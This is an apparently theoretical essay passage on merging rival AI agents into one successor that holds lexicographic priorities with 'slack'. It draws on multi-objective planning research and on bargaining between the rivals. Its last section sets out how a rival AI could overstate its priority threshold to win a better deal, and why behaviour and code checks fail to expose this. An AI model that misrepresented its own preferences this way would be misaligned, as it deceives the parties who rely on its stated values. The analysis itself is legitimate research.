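Engineers use a related method, called slack, to soften strict priorities. The planner finds the best achievable result on its first objective, then accepts a result that is worse by up to a fixed amount if this improves the next objective. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) applies the method to a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, the planner minimises travel time but may add up to 10 seconds to the expected journey to use more of these roads. When the driver is tired, reducing fatigue comes first. The paper tests the method on road maps of ten cities.

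With a slack of 10 on suffering averted, a merged successor would consider only X and Y, the options within 10 units of the best, and choose Y for its greater happiness. Slack avoids the cycle because the successor compares each option with the best one available instead of comparing options in pairs. As with the shortlist, however, removing X would change the choice from Y to Z.

Slack protects S less well than the shortlist does because it ignores S's exchange rate. Suppose the options are (12, 0) and (4, 50). S prefers the first, because 8/50 is above its exchange rate of 0.1, but a successor with a slack of 10 would choose the second. The designers could add the exchange rate as a condition, but that would turn the method back into something like the shortlist.

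The slack also has to limit the total loss across all the successor's choices. If S could lose 10 units in every decision, it could lose 1,000 over a hundred decisions. Wray and colleagues limit the total by giving each action a slack of (1 − *γ*) × *D*, where *D* is the total slack and *γ* is the discount factor. With a total of 10 and *γ* = 0.99, each action may fall short by up to 0.1, and the discounted losses can't add up to more than 10. But a successor that didn't discount the future would have *γ* = 1 and therefore no slack for any action.

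Limiting each action can also waste slack. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, report that the resulting plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They apply the slack to the whole plan instead and show that the best plan may need to be random. In their example, one route costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, while the other costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, a planner that must pick one route has to take the first, but one that may randomise takes the second 30% of the time and reduces the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7.

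Randomising would help T in the same way. With a slack of 10, a lottery that gives Z with probability 5/6 and X otherwise averts an expected 2 units of suffering and yields an expected happiness of about 833 units, compared with 500 from Y. S finds this lottery incomparable with X. But if Z comes up, S will want to switch to X, so the successor has to commit to the result beforehand.

Later work often uses slack for a more modest purpose. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a policy as nearly optimal if it falls short by no more than a set amount on each objective in turn. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that method requires very small slack and so in effect keeps the priorities strict. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also uses a small slack,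 to keep actions whose values are almost equal. Slack this small would give T almost nothing. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein come closer to a merger by letting an agent use slack in its main task to reduce harmful side effects that its designers had not foreseen.

A threshold can also be a fixed target, beyond which further gains on the first objective don't count. With a target of 6 units of suffering averted, X and Y tie on the first objective and Z falls short. T's preference then breaks the tie, so the successor ranks Y first, X second and Z last, whatever other options are available. Nebel rejects a similar use of absolute levels in ethics because it violates separability. Once the successor had averted 6 units of suffering, it would give up the chance to avert a million more to produce a little more happiness.

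The priorities could also depend on the situation, as they do for the tired and alert drivers. S and T could agree that the successor will put happiness first wherever nobody is at risk of severe suffering. Wray and colleagues prove that a single set of weights cannot always reproduce such a policy. S would have to trust the successor to recognise the risk, and T would gain little if almost every situation carried it.

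The main advantage of slack for rivals is that it is an ordinary number, which they can base on their relative strength. Suppose that, in the example with 50 units of resource, both expect a war to lead to (30, 500). A merger with slack *k* leads to (50 − *k*, 100*k*). If *k* is between 5 and 20, the merger averts more suffering and produces more happiness than the war, so both prefer to merge. S would prefer (50, 0) to any plan with a slack above 10, but it can't have (50, 0) without T's agreement.

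### Ethical views and real rivals

Ethical views rank outcomes impartially, so they are an imperfect model of rival agents. Two agents with Nebel's view would value the same things, even if their thresholds differed. Suppose one has thresholds of 10 and 100 and the other has 20 and 200. Their exchange rates are the same, so the second agent never disagrees with the first but is undecided more often. A successor that followed the first agent's preferences would therefore never go against the second's.

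A rival's top priority may instead be private, such as its own survival. Suppose one agent gives priority to averting suffering among its own people, and its rival does the same for a different people. If they divide 50 units of resource by a strict list, the agent in first place gets all 50. A slack of 10 changes the division to 40 and 10. This helps the agent in second place, but the two still have to decide who comes first.

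Ethical theories can also leave open questions that a successor must answer. Nebel's view permits either choice between incomparable options, but a successor has to choose one. Its designers also have to give it exact numbers for thresholds that the view may leave vague.

People who defend lexical priorities don't always mean them literally. Nebel points out that the philosopher John Rawls, who gave basic liberties lexical priority in his theory of justice, still thought that "in general, a lexical order cannot be strictly correct". Agents with such priorities might make exceptions when the stakes are high enough, and a large finite weight could then represent their priorities better than a threshold.

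### Overstated priorities

A rival may also exaggerate its priorities to get a better deal. Suppose the parties agree to set the slack equal to S's threshold. If S's true threshold is 10 but it claims 2, the successor chooses (48, 200) instead of (40, 1000). S averts 8 more units of suffering, and T loses 800 units of happiness.

T would find it hard to detect this from S's behaviour. Whenever S is undecided, it can choose the option that averts more suffering without acting against its own preferences, so it can behave exactly as if its threshold were 2, or even 0. T could disprove the claim only if S had once chosen an option that it would have ranked lower with the smaller threshold. An agent with an ordinary exchange rate would lose more by pretending, because it would have to turn down trades it wanted.

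Checking the successor's code would not solve this problem, because the parties in Dai's proposal verify only the new AI, and S's true threshold is a fact about an existing one.

S also has a reason to exaggerate if the parties bargain directly, because being undecided weakens its position. If war would lead to (30, 500), T could demand a slack of 30, which leads to (20, 3000). S finds this incomparable with war, so it has no clear reason to refuse. If S could convince T that its thresholds were 1 and 10, T could demand a slack of at most 21, because S would seem to prefer war to any larger slack.

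The parties could reduce the incentive to exaggerate by basing the slack on the expected results of war instead of anyone's stated threshold. For example, they could choose the midpoint between 5 and 20, which gives (37.5, 1250). This is better than war on both counts, so S prefers it whatever its threshold is. They would still have to agree on how much they would lose in a war, and each might exaggerate its strength.
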